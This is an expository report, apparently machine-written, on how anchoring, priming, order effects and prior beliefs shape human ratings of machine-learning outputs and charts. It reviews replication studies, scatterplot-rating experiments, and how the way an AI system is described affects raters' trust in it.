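# Anchoring, Priming and Order Effects in Human Evaluations of Machine-Learning Outputs

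## Anchoring, priming and order effects, and how well each is established

Many claims about machine-learning systems rest on people's judgments. People score a chatbot's answers, label the pictures that train a classifier, read charts of a model's results, or say whether an explanation helped them understand what a model did. These judgments depend partly on what a person saw, heard or answered shortly before. Psychologists have studied this dependence for half a century under the names anchoring, priming and order effects. Some of their experiments give the same result in nearly every laboratory that repeats them, but others have failed to replicate.

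In this report, a rater is a person whose judgments are the data of a study. The study team designs and runs the study and analyses the results. An item is one thing a rater judges, such as an answer, an image with its explanation, or a chart.

### Where earlier information gets in

Suppose a language model answers school physics questions and writes a short explanation of each answer. A study team recruits forty raters and asks each of them to score thirty explanations from 1 (no help) to 7 (very helpful). Before a rater scores explanation number twelve, earlier information has had at least five ways in:

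- The instructions may mention that an older version of the model averaged 5, which gives the rater a number to start from.
- Two superb explanations among the practice items set a different standard from two poor ones.
- The rater has just read explanation eleven and given it a score.
- The screen may show the model's answer, perhaps with a stated confidence of 95%, before the rater has worked out the physics.
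- An earlier question, such as "Did you notice any mistakes?", sends the rater looking for mistakes.

Anchoring pulls a judgment towards an earlier value or answer, even an irrelevant one. The average of 5 in the instructions is a likely anchor. Priming occurs when an earlier stimulus influences how a person perceives or answers a later one, often without the person's awareness. Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair give a textbook example in *A Framework for Studying Biases in Visualization Research*, in which people more easily complete "so_p" as "soup" after hearing "butter" and "spoon", and as "soap" after "shower" and "water". An order effect is any change in judgments caused by the sequence of items or questions. Order effects include primacy, which favours the early ones, and recency, which favours the late ones.

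Assimilation is a shift of a judgment towards an earlier stimulus, and contrast is a shift away from it. Carryover is the part of a rater's response to one condition that persists into the next. For example, irritation with a wordy model may lower the scores a rater gives to the terse model that follows.

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a judgment. Anchoring describes the direction in which a judgment shifts, priming describes how earlier material influences it through memory, and an order effect is a difference in scores that a team finds by changing the order of the items. All three could be involved in a generous score for explanation eleven.

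These effects differ from random error, which has no direction and shrinks when ratings are averaged. A rater who gives the same explanation a 4 today and a 5 tomorrow, for no reason, shows random error. A study team can estimate it with a hidden repeat, an item shown to the same rater again without notice. Fatigue and learning do have a direction, but they depend on how many items came before, not which ones. To distinguish them from anchoring or contrast, the team keeps an item's position fixed and varies what precedes it. For example, half the raters see item twelve after a strong explanation and half see it after a weak one. Counterbalancing means assigning raters to different orders so that each condition appears equally often in each position. It spreads fatigue and learning evenly over the conditions but does not remove them.

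### When an influence is a bias

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) starts from an encyclopedia's definition of cognitive bias as systematic error in judgment. It also records the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that mental shortcuts work well in their usual surroundings and go wrong mainly in unsuitable ones. On either view, we can call a judgment an error only if we have a standard to compare it with.

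A random number carries no information about the item being rated, so any average shift towards it is bias. A model's answer usually does carry information, so some shift towards it can be justified. For example, a rater choosing between options A and B, working alone, puts the chance of A at 60%. The model answers B, and it is right 80% of the time on questions like this one. If the model's errors are independent of the rater's, Bayes' rule gives odds for A of (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375, or a 27% chance, and the rater ought to switch to B. If the model is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives odds of about 1.23, or a 55% chance, and the rater ought to stay with A. The rater is biased if they give the model's answer more or less weight than its accuracy warrants, and the size of the bias is the difference between the two weights.

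Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. A rater who sensibly follows a model that is right 80% of the time will accept some wrong answers, so a count of accepted errors is not enough to show that the rater reasoned badly.

A second standard is whether the judgment serves the study's purpose, and for evaluation this often matters more. Many labelling projects use pre-annotation, in which a model suggests a label and a rater confirms or corrects it. Raters may have good reason to defer to the model, but a team that then measures the model's accuracy against those labels is partly grading the model against itself, which can make the labels useless for evaluation.

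### The classic anchoring experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in groups that got 10 and 45% in groups that got 65. The medians differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, a ratio (called the anchoring index) of 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

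People can also produce the anchor themselves. In the same article, two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result, which was smaller in the ascending order, so this order effect is also an anchoring effect.

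Expertise does not seem to protect people from anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study of trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. The judges read a case file with a sentencing demand from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. Estate agents also valued a house higher when its listing price was higher, but some of that shift may have been reasonable, because a listing price is real information about a house.

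### Why an earlier value pulls, or pushes

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, judges it too high or too low, moves in the right direction, and stops too soon. In one version of this account, the person stops at the first value that seems acceptable, which is the near edge of the plausible range. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and work downwards until a figure sounds possible. This account doesn't explain why plausible anchors also influence estimates, since a person who finds the anchor plausible has no reason to adjust.

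Mussweiler and colleagues prefer their own explanation, selective accessibility. To compare the African share of the United Nations with 65%, a person tests the possibility that it is 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit ("Africa is a huge continent"). When asked for an estimate, the person relies on these facts because they come to mind most easily. By this account, a rater in the physics study who has read "another rater gave this a 6" would look for reasons why the explanation might deserve a 6, find a few, and give it a 5 instead of the 4 they would have given unprompted.

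Their best evidence is a reaction-time experiment. Participants judged whether the average price of a German car was higher or lower than an anchor of either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, and then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. They recognised words like "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high anchor, and words associated with cheap cars faster after the low one. In another experiment, people who compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with an anchor later shifted their estimates of its height more than their estimates of its width, which counts against the idea that the number alone causes the effect.

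This account comes from the theory's proponents, and whether it is correct is still an open question. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, a 2021 paper by Bahník, denies the theory's central step. Insufficient adjustment is also disputed. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (2019) argues for it, while *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction from an anchor. A simpler possibility is that participants assume the experimenter had a reason to mention a number, and so treat it as a hint. That cannot explain the wheel-of-fortune result, but it may explain much of the effect of putting "previous average: 5" in a study's instructions.

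All of these accounts predict assimilation. Ratings on a scale also depend on the other items, because a rater has to decide what a 3 or a 6 means and can only do so by looking at the range of items. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory holds that people judge each stimulus against a running average of what they have encountered, both in the task and before it. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, the judgment is instead a weighted mix of how far up the range the item lies and the share of other items it ranks above.

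Parducci's theory predicts that the same explanation will score higher in a weak set than in a strong one. Suppose its true quality is 50 out of 100. In a weak set with qualities 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, it lies 80% of the way up the range and beats three of the four others (75%). Weighting the two values equally gives 0.775, or 5.65 on a 1-to-7 scale. In a strong set with qualities 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90, its range value drops to 20%, its rank value to 25% and its score to 2.35. Helson's theory also predicts a lower score in the strong set, because the average quality there is 66, compared with 34 in the weak set. When two sets have the same average but differ in spread or in the explanation's rank, only Parducci's theory predicts different scores.

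An earlier score for the same item tends to act as a candidate answer and pull the new score toward it. When the earlier item is a different one of higher or lower quality, it tends to become part of the rater's standard of comparison, which shifts the next score away from it. A rater who has just given explanation eleven a 6 has both a high number in mind and a high standard of comparison. The two effects can cancel out, which is one reason why a null result for the previous item does not prove that it had no effect.

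It also matters whether contrast changes the rater's opinion of an explanation or only the number the rater gives it. If only the number changes, the rater still ranks the explanations correctly and would correctly answer a question such as "which of these two is better?" However, comparing scores from raters who saw different sets would give wrong results.

### Early evidence against late evidence

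Raters sometimes form a single judgment from many pieces of evidence, as when they read thirty explanations and then rate the system overall. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of when early evidence should have more influence on such a judgment and when late evidence should. In their model, the current belief is an anchor that each new piece of evidence adjusts.

In the version for evidence that speaks for or against a claim, belief S runs from 0 to 1. Favourable evidence of strength s raises belief by s × (1 − S), and unfavourable evidence lowers it by s × S, leaving aside two constants for how sensitive the person is. Unfavourable evidence therefore lowers a high belief more than a low one, and the piece seen last has more influence on the final belief. For example, a person who starts at 0.5 and sees one favourable and one unfavourable piece, each of strength 0.5,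 goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375 if the favourable piece comes first. In the reverse order, belief goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625.

This happens when people state their belief after every piece, so the model predicts recency for short series with step-by-step answers. If people answer only at the end and the pieces are simple, they can take the first piece as a starting point and make one adjustment for all the rest, which gives primacy. If the pieces are complicated, people have to process them one at a time even when asked to answer only at the end, and recency returns. In long series, attention flags and later pieces move belief less and less, which pushes towards primacy whether people answer after each piece or only at the end.

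Hogarth and Einhorn's model therefore predicts that the overall verdict on the physics model would depend most on the early explanations if there were thirty, and on the last one if there were four dense ones. They built their model to explain conflicting results in the literature, so its fit to those results is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be. It is a reasonable first guess about the direction of the order effect, but it is of little use for predicting the thirty separate scores, since each concerns a different item.

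### The replication record

The best evidence on which of these effects are real comes from two large projects in which dozens of laboratories ran identical procedures. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. On a seven-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.3 is a shift of 0.45 points.

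In the table, the product-name result comes from the 2018 project and everything else from the 2014 one.

| What came earlier or differed | Original d | Replication d | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A number clearly too high or too low, before an estimate (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 5,284 to 5,627 |
| Answer options covering a low or a high range | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5,899 |
| Order of two related questions | 0.16 | 0.30 | 6,276 |
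| A high or low number in a product's name | 0.30 | 0.04 | 6,826 |
| A flag in photographs, before political questions | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4,896 |
| Faint banknotes behind the page, before questions on the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 6,333 |

Numerical anchoring is one of the best-established effects in psychology. It appeared in all 36 samples on all four questions, which included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The figure of 0.93 comes from a different design and averages over 15 questions, so it does not mean that the effect simply doubled. The study team also chose the anchors rather than drawing them at random, and participants may have read them as hints.

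Other studies have also found anchoring. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) found the Everest effect in every online sample, and a larger one among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk than among members of another panel who had failed that panel's screening. Removing inattentive raters may therefore increase anchoring in the remaining sample. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022), a much smaller study, higher anchors led to higher answers in seven of eight tasks.

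An incidental anchor is a number that is present while a person judges something unrelated to it. In the original experiment, 207 people estimated what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average estimate was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. In the replication, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%. The original researchers had worried that the number keys on a keyboard might interfere, so 11 sites used paper and pencil, and at those sites the tiny difference was reversed. The replication makes it much harder to rely on an older experiment in which people who copied out pages of high numbers then gave higher estimates of future cancer cases.

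Priming of word recognition and perception is robust. Neely showed in 1977 that people recognise "robin" as a word faster after "bird", and Zwaan and colleagues (2018) reproduced associative and repetition priming online, even with participants who had done the task before. Behavioural or "social" priming, in which a subtle cue is claimed to change attitudes or conduct, has a poor replication record. In the most famous case, John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences with words about old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no such effect. The flag and banknote experiments also failed to replicate, and restricting the analysis to people who did those tasks first made no difference.

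In *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, a set of replies to the 2014 project, Monin and Oppenheimer point out that a replication with a single set of materials tests only those materials, and they urge researchers to use several versions. This is good advice for a study team, but it is a weak defence of social priming, because the original flag and banknote effects were larger than the effect in any of the 36 samples.

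The evidence for order effects is also mixed. People were more willing to let North Korean reporters into their country after a question about letting their own country's reporters into North Korea, and this effect replicated at d = 0.30. But the order of whole, unrelated tasks hardly mattered in either project, so order seems to matter when one question is related to the next.

### What a study team can rely on

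A number or answer that raters see as a possible response to their question will probably shift their responses, especially when they are unsure. A team should plan for this without running a pilot to confirm it. It should also expect the range of answer options to affect the answers, and a question to affect responses to a closely related one that follows it. Contrast between successive items has a long experimental history and a clear mechanism, but neither project tested it, and a team can't know its size in a given study without measuring it. A version number in the model's name or a picture in the background of the page can be among the team's lowest priorities.

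Claims about who is prone to anchoring, or what weakens it, are less well established than the effect itself. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* implies that a team cannot expect to screen out people who are prone to anchoring. Francis (2024), in *Evidence that publication bias contaminated studies on visual event boundaries*, examined seven preregistered experiments in which anchoring weakened after people crossed a visual boundary while walking through a virtual environment. All seven succeeded, although their samples were so small that some should have failed by chance. In the 2018 project, the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and it is fair to apply a similar discount to any striking single experiment.

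Almost all of this evidence comes from people making estimates about mountains, phones and prison terms. Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty biases that might distort how people read machine-learned rules, and said that experiments on machine-learning material were still needed. The direction of an effect probably carries over from a question about Mount Everest to a seven-point score for a physics explanation, but its size may well not.

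## Why people draw different conclusions from the same chart

Charts are useful for measuring the size of these effects outside the usual questions of laboratory psychology, because researchers can show everyone the same dots and change only what came before. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, by Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair, reports five studies that did this between summer 2016 and spring 2017, with 726 participants after exclusions. Each participant judged how clearly two groups of coloured dots were separated in scatterplots. People make the same judgment about machine-learning systems when they look at a plot of a classifier's data and decide whether it has two distinct classes.

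The researchers looked through 816 scatterplots that two experts had already rated and began to suspect that the rating of an unclear plot depended partly on the rating just before it.

### Five studies of one judgment

In the first study, 180 raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 18 practice plots and then four sets of three, each with two clear plots of the same kind followed by a target. The experts had disagreed about two of the targets and agreed about the other two. Before each target, one group saw clearly separated plots and the other saw clearly mixed ones. Ratings differed slightly between the groups on one ambiguous target, hardly at all on the other, and not at all on the clear ones. This result was weak, but the plots varied in shape, density and number of dots, which could have hidden an effect.

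The researchers therefore generated their own plots. Each had two round clouds of dots, and only the distance between their centres varied, from 0 to 4 standard deviations. In the second study, 43 students rated 50 of these plots from 1 (clearly non-separable) to 5 (clearly separable). The researchers used the ratings to pick a clearly mixed plot (distance 0), a clearly separated one (2.92) and an ambiguous target (2), which got middling ratings and which students disagreed about a lot.

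In the third study, 196 raters each made only four judgments: a clear plot, the target, the opposite clear plot, and the target again. Half began with the mixed plot and half with the separated one. Between the two pairs, they spent about two minutes rating drawings of networks so that the first pair would fade from memory. They answered with an unmarked slider because on a five-point scale most people would probably have given the target a 3 both times.

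The two groups' average ratings of the target were nearly identical the first time they saw it, though they should have differed if the clear plot had influenced them. The groups did disagree the second time, and only the group that began with the mixed plot changed its rating. The researchers suspected that the practice items explained the initial agreement, because everyone had started with one clearly separable and one clearly non-separable example and so had seen both ends of the scale before the experiment began.

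The fourth study used 243 new raters and no practice items, but was otherwise the same. This time, people who had started with the separated plot gave lower ratings than the other group to every plot, including the separated one. Neither group changed its rating of the target between the first and second showing. It looks as if two practice items had been enough to give both groups the same scale, but the evidence comes from comparing two separately recruited samples, not from randomly assigning raters to practice or no practice.

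In the fifth study, 64 students and colleagues of the researchers, all unfamiliar with the design, rated randomly generated plots using the keys 1 to 5. They could each rate up to 1,000 plots and were told to stop when they could no longer concentrate. Of the 35,105 ratings they produced, the researchers discarded 7,257 (about a fifth) as outliers and analysed the remaining 27,848.

### What the fitted line means

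The researchers predicted each rating from the distance in the current plot and the distance in the plot before it, which makes this a lagged regression:

rating = 0.613 + 0.996 × current distance + 0.073 × previous distance

The ambiguous target has a distance of 2. Its predicted rating is 0.613 + 1.992 = 2.61 after a completely mixed plot (distance 0) and 2.90 after a plot with a distance of 4. The previous plot can therefore change the rating of the same dots by about 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This is the largest shift possible under the model, since distances ran only from 0 to 4. If distances are spread evenly over that range, two randomly chosen previous plots differ by 1.33 on average, so the typical shift is about 0.1 points.

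The coefficient for the previous plot is about 7% of the coefficient for the current one. Its standard error is only 0.005, so the true coefficient is very unlikely to be zero, but nearly 28,000 judgments are enough to detect even a small effect. The published figures imply that the previous plot accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.89, three times the largest shift the previous plot could produce.

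A straight line is not ideal for a five-step scale because it assumes that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 4 and 5. The researchers also fitted an ordinal model, which doesn't make this assumption. In that model, each extra unit of previous distance multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.18, so going from 0 to 4 roughly doubles them. Each extra unit of current distance multiplies the odds by 7.94.

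An effect this small is mostly a nuisance when every rater sees the plots in a different random order, because the increases and decreases in ratings cancel out. It would be more serious if every rater saw one model's plots right after another model's.

### A push from the first plot and a pull from the last

These two results seem to contradict each other. In the fourth study, starting with a separated plot lowered later ratings (contrast). In the fifth, a separated plot raised the rating of the next plot (assimilation). Calero Valdez and colleagues call the first effect anchoring and the second priming, which obscures the opposite directions of the shifts.

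Both can be true, because a rater may use the first plot to decide how to use the scale and also be influenced by the plot she has just seen. A rater in the fourth study didn't know how far apart the groups would get. If her first plot showed two well-separated clouds, she might have set the slider at three-quarters to leave room for something even clearer, and then had to rate everything else lower. If her first plot was a complete mixture, she might have left some room at the bottom and rated everything else higher. She makes this decision once and sticks to it. A rater in the fifth study soon saw plots from the whole range and could settle on how to use the five keys, which makes a small pull from the previous plot detectable.

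A single equation can contain both effects if each rater has a personal constant, set largely by the first items, and 0.073 × previous distance is added to it. The published regression has one constant for all 64 people, so it could not have detected the first effect. The fourth study was also poorly suited to detecting the second, because the regression line predicts a difference of only 0.073 × 2.92 = 0.21 points between a target that follows the separated plot and one that follows the mixed plot. Raters could easily have hidden that difference by remembering and repeating their first answer, a possibility the researchers raise. None of the five studies tested the slider explanation, so it is still a conjecture.

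The cause of the pull is also uncertain. The researchers conclude that only priming can explain it, because the order was random. But someone who tends to press the same key twice would produce the same pattern without seeing the dots any differently. The researchers' model can't separate these explanations because it includes only the previous distance, which largely determines the previous key.

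There are other reasons to treat the numbers with care. The work was exploratory, and the researchers changed the design after each result. In the third and fourth studies, the slider started in the middle, and ratings of the target clustered in two groups, one on each side of the middle. The researchers think raters felt they had to move the slider, even though the middle was a sensible answer for an ambiguous plot. That would turn a slight leaning into a large difference in ratings. In the fifth study, 64 people each gave hundreds of ratings, but the model has no terms for individual raters, so the standard error is probably too small. Readers also can't tell from the published results whether most raters showed the pull or a few showed it strongly. The researchers did notice that some people used mainly the top of the scale and others mainly the bottom.

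The previous plot's pull on a rating is probably real, because random ordering rules out most other explanations for the link. The 7% estimate comes from artificial clouds of dots, and there is little reason to expect the same figure in another task.

### Tools with several views

People who evaluate a system often have to choose where to look among several linked charts, and their training can influence that choice. Cho, Wesslen and colleagues tested this in *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics* using CrystalBall, a tool that finds mentions of future events in tweets and shows them on a map, on a calendar and in two supporting views. They analysed data from 81 people, each randomly assigned a number, either 8 or 152, and a training video that began the analysis from either the map or the calendar. Participants first judged whether the number of protests in California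 over two weeks in November 2016 was higher or lower than their assigned number, then estimated it.

After about 25 minutes with the tool, the people given 8 estimated 21.1 protests on average and those given 152 estimated 52.7. The anchoring index, using means instead of medians, is 31.6/144 = 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. So having relevant data on the screen did not remove the anchoring effect. The study had no group without an anchor, so the low number may have lowered estimates, the high number may have raised them, or both.

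The choice of video affected how much time people spent in each view, but the number had no detectable effect on this. People who watched the map video spent much more time on the map than on the calendar, while those who watched the calendar video showed no clear preference. The choice of video made no detectable difference to the final estimates.

Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making about Misinformation*, asked whether such training makes people more or less accurate. Their 94 participants, nearly all master's students, used a tool called Verifi to decide whether each of eight anonymised Twitter news accounts was real or a suspected source of misinformation. Its main views were a network of retweets and mentions and a display of language features such as anger and fear. There were six groups:

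- Two groups got no training video, and one of these also got no written hints.
- Two groups watched a video covering both main views, in opposite orders, and got hints for both.
- Two groups watched a video about only one of the views and got hints for that view.

The researchers expected the third and fourth groups to do best. Those groups got 70% to 72% of the accounts right, but the group with no video and no hints did at least as well. The group trained only on the network got 61%, but its interval overlapped with the others. The order of the two views in the video made little difference to accuracy, confidence or session length.

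Training made people more confident. The researchers call this effect strong, but the two differences they single out in their regression lie outside a 66% interval, which is a lenient standard. Training on the language view also led people to use it more. Training on the network view didn't increase its use, perhaps because people liked that view anyway. Accuracy varied far more between accounts than between groups. Nearly everyone recognised the New York Times as real, but most people got Time magazine wrong.

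With about 16 people per group and eight decisions each, Wesslen and colleagues could easily have missed a drop of several percentage points, so these two experiments don't show that training videos are harmless. They do show that training can change where people look, and possibly how sure they are, without an obvious change in their answers. A team that records only the answers would miss these effects. Both research teams logged clicks and other actions, and a team can also use such logs to detect one-sided use of a tool while people are still working.

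### What people already believe

Some disagreements come from beliefs people held long before they saw the previous chart. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed people the same scatterplots with different variable names. They first asked ten people whether a trend or clusters stood out more in each of 30 unlabelled scatterplots, and kept nine on which the vote split five to five. They then added pairs of variable names for which an earlier survey had found either a strong belief in cause and effect (study time and grades) or almost none (travel time to school and grades).

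Sixty people recruited online each saw all nine plots and described the main thing they noticed. Raters often saw whatever the names suggested:

| What raters mentioned | At least one strong causal belief | Only weak causal beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trend as the main observation | 320 of 360 (89%) | 56 of 180 (31%) |
| Clusters as the main observation | 31 of 360 (9%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| Explicit cause and effect | 123 of 360 (34%) | at most 5 of 180 (3%) |
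| Uncertain wording | 33 of 360 (9%) | 76 of 180 (42%) |

Raters drew different conclusions from the same weakly patterned plot depending on how its axes were labelled. All ten raters who saw the labels "heart rate" and "income" reported no correlation, but many of those who saw smoking frequency and severity of liver disorder wrote that smoking makes the disorder worse. Everyone also treated alcohol consumption as the cause of blood pressure changes, even when alcohol was on the vertical axis and blood pressure on the horizontal one, against the usual convention for cause and effect.

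Ten more people thought aloud while reading the charts in person. When the pattern matched their beliefs, they accepted it and added detail from their own knowledge, for instance by explaining a cluster of expensive cars as racing cars. When it didn't, they looked for reasons to discount it. One rater saw credit risk rise with savings and suggested the data came from people who like risky investments. Three of the ten said at some point that they did not trust a chart at all.

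These percentages are less precise than they look because they count coded comments, with several from each person. Wang and colleagues also took the beliefs from survey averages instead of measuring them in each rater. Still, the difference between 89% and 31% is much larger than the effect of a previous scatterplot, though the comparison is loose because the outcomes differ. It isn't obvious that the raters made a mistake. The researchers had chosen plots in which the two patterns were about equally strong, and it is reasonable to use what one knows about smoking to choose between them. Using prior knowledge becomes a problem when a study team wants to know what the chart alone conveys. For example, a rater who sees "model size" and "accuracy" on the axes probably expects a trend before looking at the data.

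Beliefs also affect what people learn from a chart that explains a model's prediction. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this with feature explanations, which show how much each piece of input raised or lowered a prediction. In their first experiment, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers after reading ten traits of each. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with help from a model, and then judged the original ten borrowers again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the model's prediction, and the other also saw coloured bars from LIME, a method that estimates each trait's contribution by fitting a simple linear model to the model's predictions for inputs close to the case being explained.

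Predictions alone had no significant effect once the help was gone, but the bars had a lasting effect on the weight people gave to some traits. People had already believed that competitive borrowers repay less often and patient ones more often, and the bars showed the same pattern. In the last stage, the bars had raised the weight on competitiveness by 149% and on patience by 59%. People had relied most on agreeableness, which the bars showed hardly mattered. Its weight dropped by 45% while the bars were visible, then returned to about its earlier level.

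The group with explanations also made worse decisions afterwards. Its accuracy in the last stage was 56.5%, compared with 62.7% for the group that saw only predictions, although both had started at about 60%. Its members had become too reluctant to lend to very competitive borrowers. Working with explanations therefore affects people's decisions in a later condition without them.

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Before and after estimating apartment prices, 153 property professionals stated how much they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or subtracted from the price per square metre. Their beliefs changed by an average of €166 without any help, €165 with a model's predictions, and €299 with predictions and explanations. The explanations came from SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

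Among experts who saw explanations, final beliefs followed the explanations about 50% more closely when the explanation had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief. Agreement made no difference for beliefs held with low confidence, so the asymmetry must come mainly from the confident ones. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, arguing that someone following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. That holds if people know how reliable the explanations are. An expert who is unsure about the model has some reason to trust it less when it contradicts something she knows well. People's behavior in the lending experiment is harder to excuse, because the explanations there made their decisions worse.

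### Separating the causes of a disagreement

If one rater gives a scatterplot a 2 for separability and another gives it a 4, the scores alone don't show why they disagree. Testing each possible reason requires its own comparison.

| Possible reason | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier exposure | The same plot and labels, with raters randomly assigned to different preceding items |
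| Prior knowledge | The same dots and preceding items, with raters randomly assigned to different variable names or none |
| Scale use | Raters' scores for plots against the same raters' choices of the clearer plot in a pair |
| Ambiguity in the data | Disagreement about this plot against disagreement about clear plots, with labels and preceding items held constant |

To isolate the effect of earlier exposure, a team has to decide which earlier item it means. In the fourth scatterplot study, the first plot a rater saw was also the one immediately before the first target, so a push away from that plot and a pull toward it could have partly cancelled in the rating of that target. A team can separate the two effects by varying the first item and the immediately preceding item independently, with enough neutral plots in between. Showing the same person the target twice is a weaker test, because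 people remember their answers.

When testing the effect of prior knowledge, a version of the chart without labels is worth the extra raters. Wang and colleagues used unlabelled plots only to choose their materials, so their main results show a large gap between strong and weak beliefs, but not how much each set of labels changed what people saw compared with no labels.

If two raters consistently pick the same plot in a pair as the clearer one, they probably see the same thing but use the rating scale differently. The difference between groups in the fourth study might well disappear in a paired comparison, because it also appeared for the clear plots, as one would expect if raters had merely shifted their use of the slider.

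If raters have seen the same preceding items, read the same labels and use the scale alike, but still disagree more about this plot than about others, the remaining explanation is that the plot is ambiguous. Repeating the plot without telling raters can then show whether individual raters waver. If the same person answers 2 once and 4 another time, the plot supports both readings for that person. If one person always answers 2 and another always answers 4, they may have different ideas of what "separable" means, and the team should ask them. In both cases, an average of 3 would be a poor summary because it suggests a moderate verdict that nobody gave.

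## Writing the instructions, questions and rating scales

Random ordering evens out the influence of preceding items, but it can't remove a bias that comes from the instructions. If all raters read the same instructions, a sentence in them that raises scores will raise them throughout the study.

### Describing the system

Most studies begin by telling raters what kind of system they are about to judge. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023) tested how such descriptions affected people who talked to a chatbot about mental health. In one experiment, 160 people used a chatbot built on GPT-3 after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. In another, 150 people read the same kinds of description but talked to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

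| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No motives | Manipulative | Caring | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-3 gives effective advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
| GPT-3 is generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 0.78 |

Here p is the probability of differences at least this large if the descriptions had no effect. For GPT-3, the gap in trust between the caring and manipulative groups was large, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8. For ELIZA, there was almost no gap. Its ratings were so low that the manipulative description could hardly have reduced them, but the caring description didn't raise them even though there was room to do so.

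The MIT Media Lab's summary of the study emphasises the motive people perceived rather than the one they had read about. The gap in trust is much larger when people are grouped by perceived motive (5.17 against 2.38), but they named that motive after the conversation, and a good conversation may have convinced them that the chatbot cared. Comparing the groups as assigned gives a fairer estimate, though it may still include real differences in output, because GPT-3 responds to what people write and suspicious people may write differently.

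Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, avoided this problem by producing the output in the same way for everyone. They gave 42 students a practice job interview and later asked them to score some of their own answers for conciseness and anxiety. Half the students then read that a graduate student had built a basic AI model from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had trained an advanced model on 63 million news articles. Both groups then saw scores that were presented as the model's but came from trained human coders. The students then scored their answers again.

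Students who had read about the advanced model moved their own scores closer to the system's. Based on the published ranks, a randomly chosen student from this group would move more than one from the other group about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. These students also agreed more with the written advice and were more willing to apply it. Their trust in the system and willingness to reuse it were not significantly higher, but a sample of 42 could easily miss a moderate difference. The students had to pass a quiz on the description, so they probably paid it more attention than most raters would.

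Some researchers have told participants they had AI assistance when they didn't. Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would analyse their webcam image to choose word puzzles that suited them. This raised their expectations and, in a second experiment, their ratings of their own performance, but the researchers found no significant effect on error rates. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, which they described as AI-assisted in two of three conditions. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse. Their workload, usability ratings and actual performance did not differ detectably, though the sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a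 medium-sized effect.

A negative description of an AI may not lower people's expectations of it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told some people that a fictitious AI had improved earlier users' performance on a letter-recognition task, and others that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and an online study of 95 people gave the same result.

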